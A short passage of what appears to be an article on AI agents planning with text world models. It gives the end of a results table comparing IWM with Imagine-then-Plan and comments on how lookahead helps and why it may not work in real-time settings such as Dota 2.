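| IWM, learns to predict results as part of policy training | 82.8% | 57.6% | 56.2% |
| Imagine-then-Plan with a trained policy | 85.1% | 58.9% | 60.2% |

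Lookahead clearly helped agents without special training. When the policy had been trained, lookahead added at most a few percentage points over IWM, which puts the same kind of knowledge into the policy. Some of that gain may come from reinforcement learning, which Liu and colleagues also used to train their agent.

A text world model can start predicting from any situation that fits into its input, and these tasks don't advance while the agent thinks. But in Dota 2, the agent would have to write out and read its predictions within 0.133 seconds.
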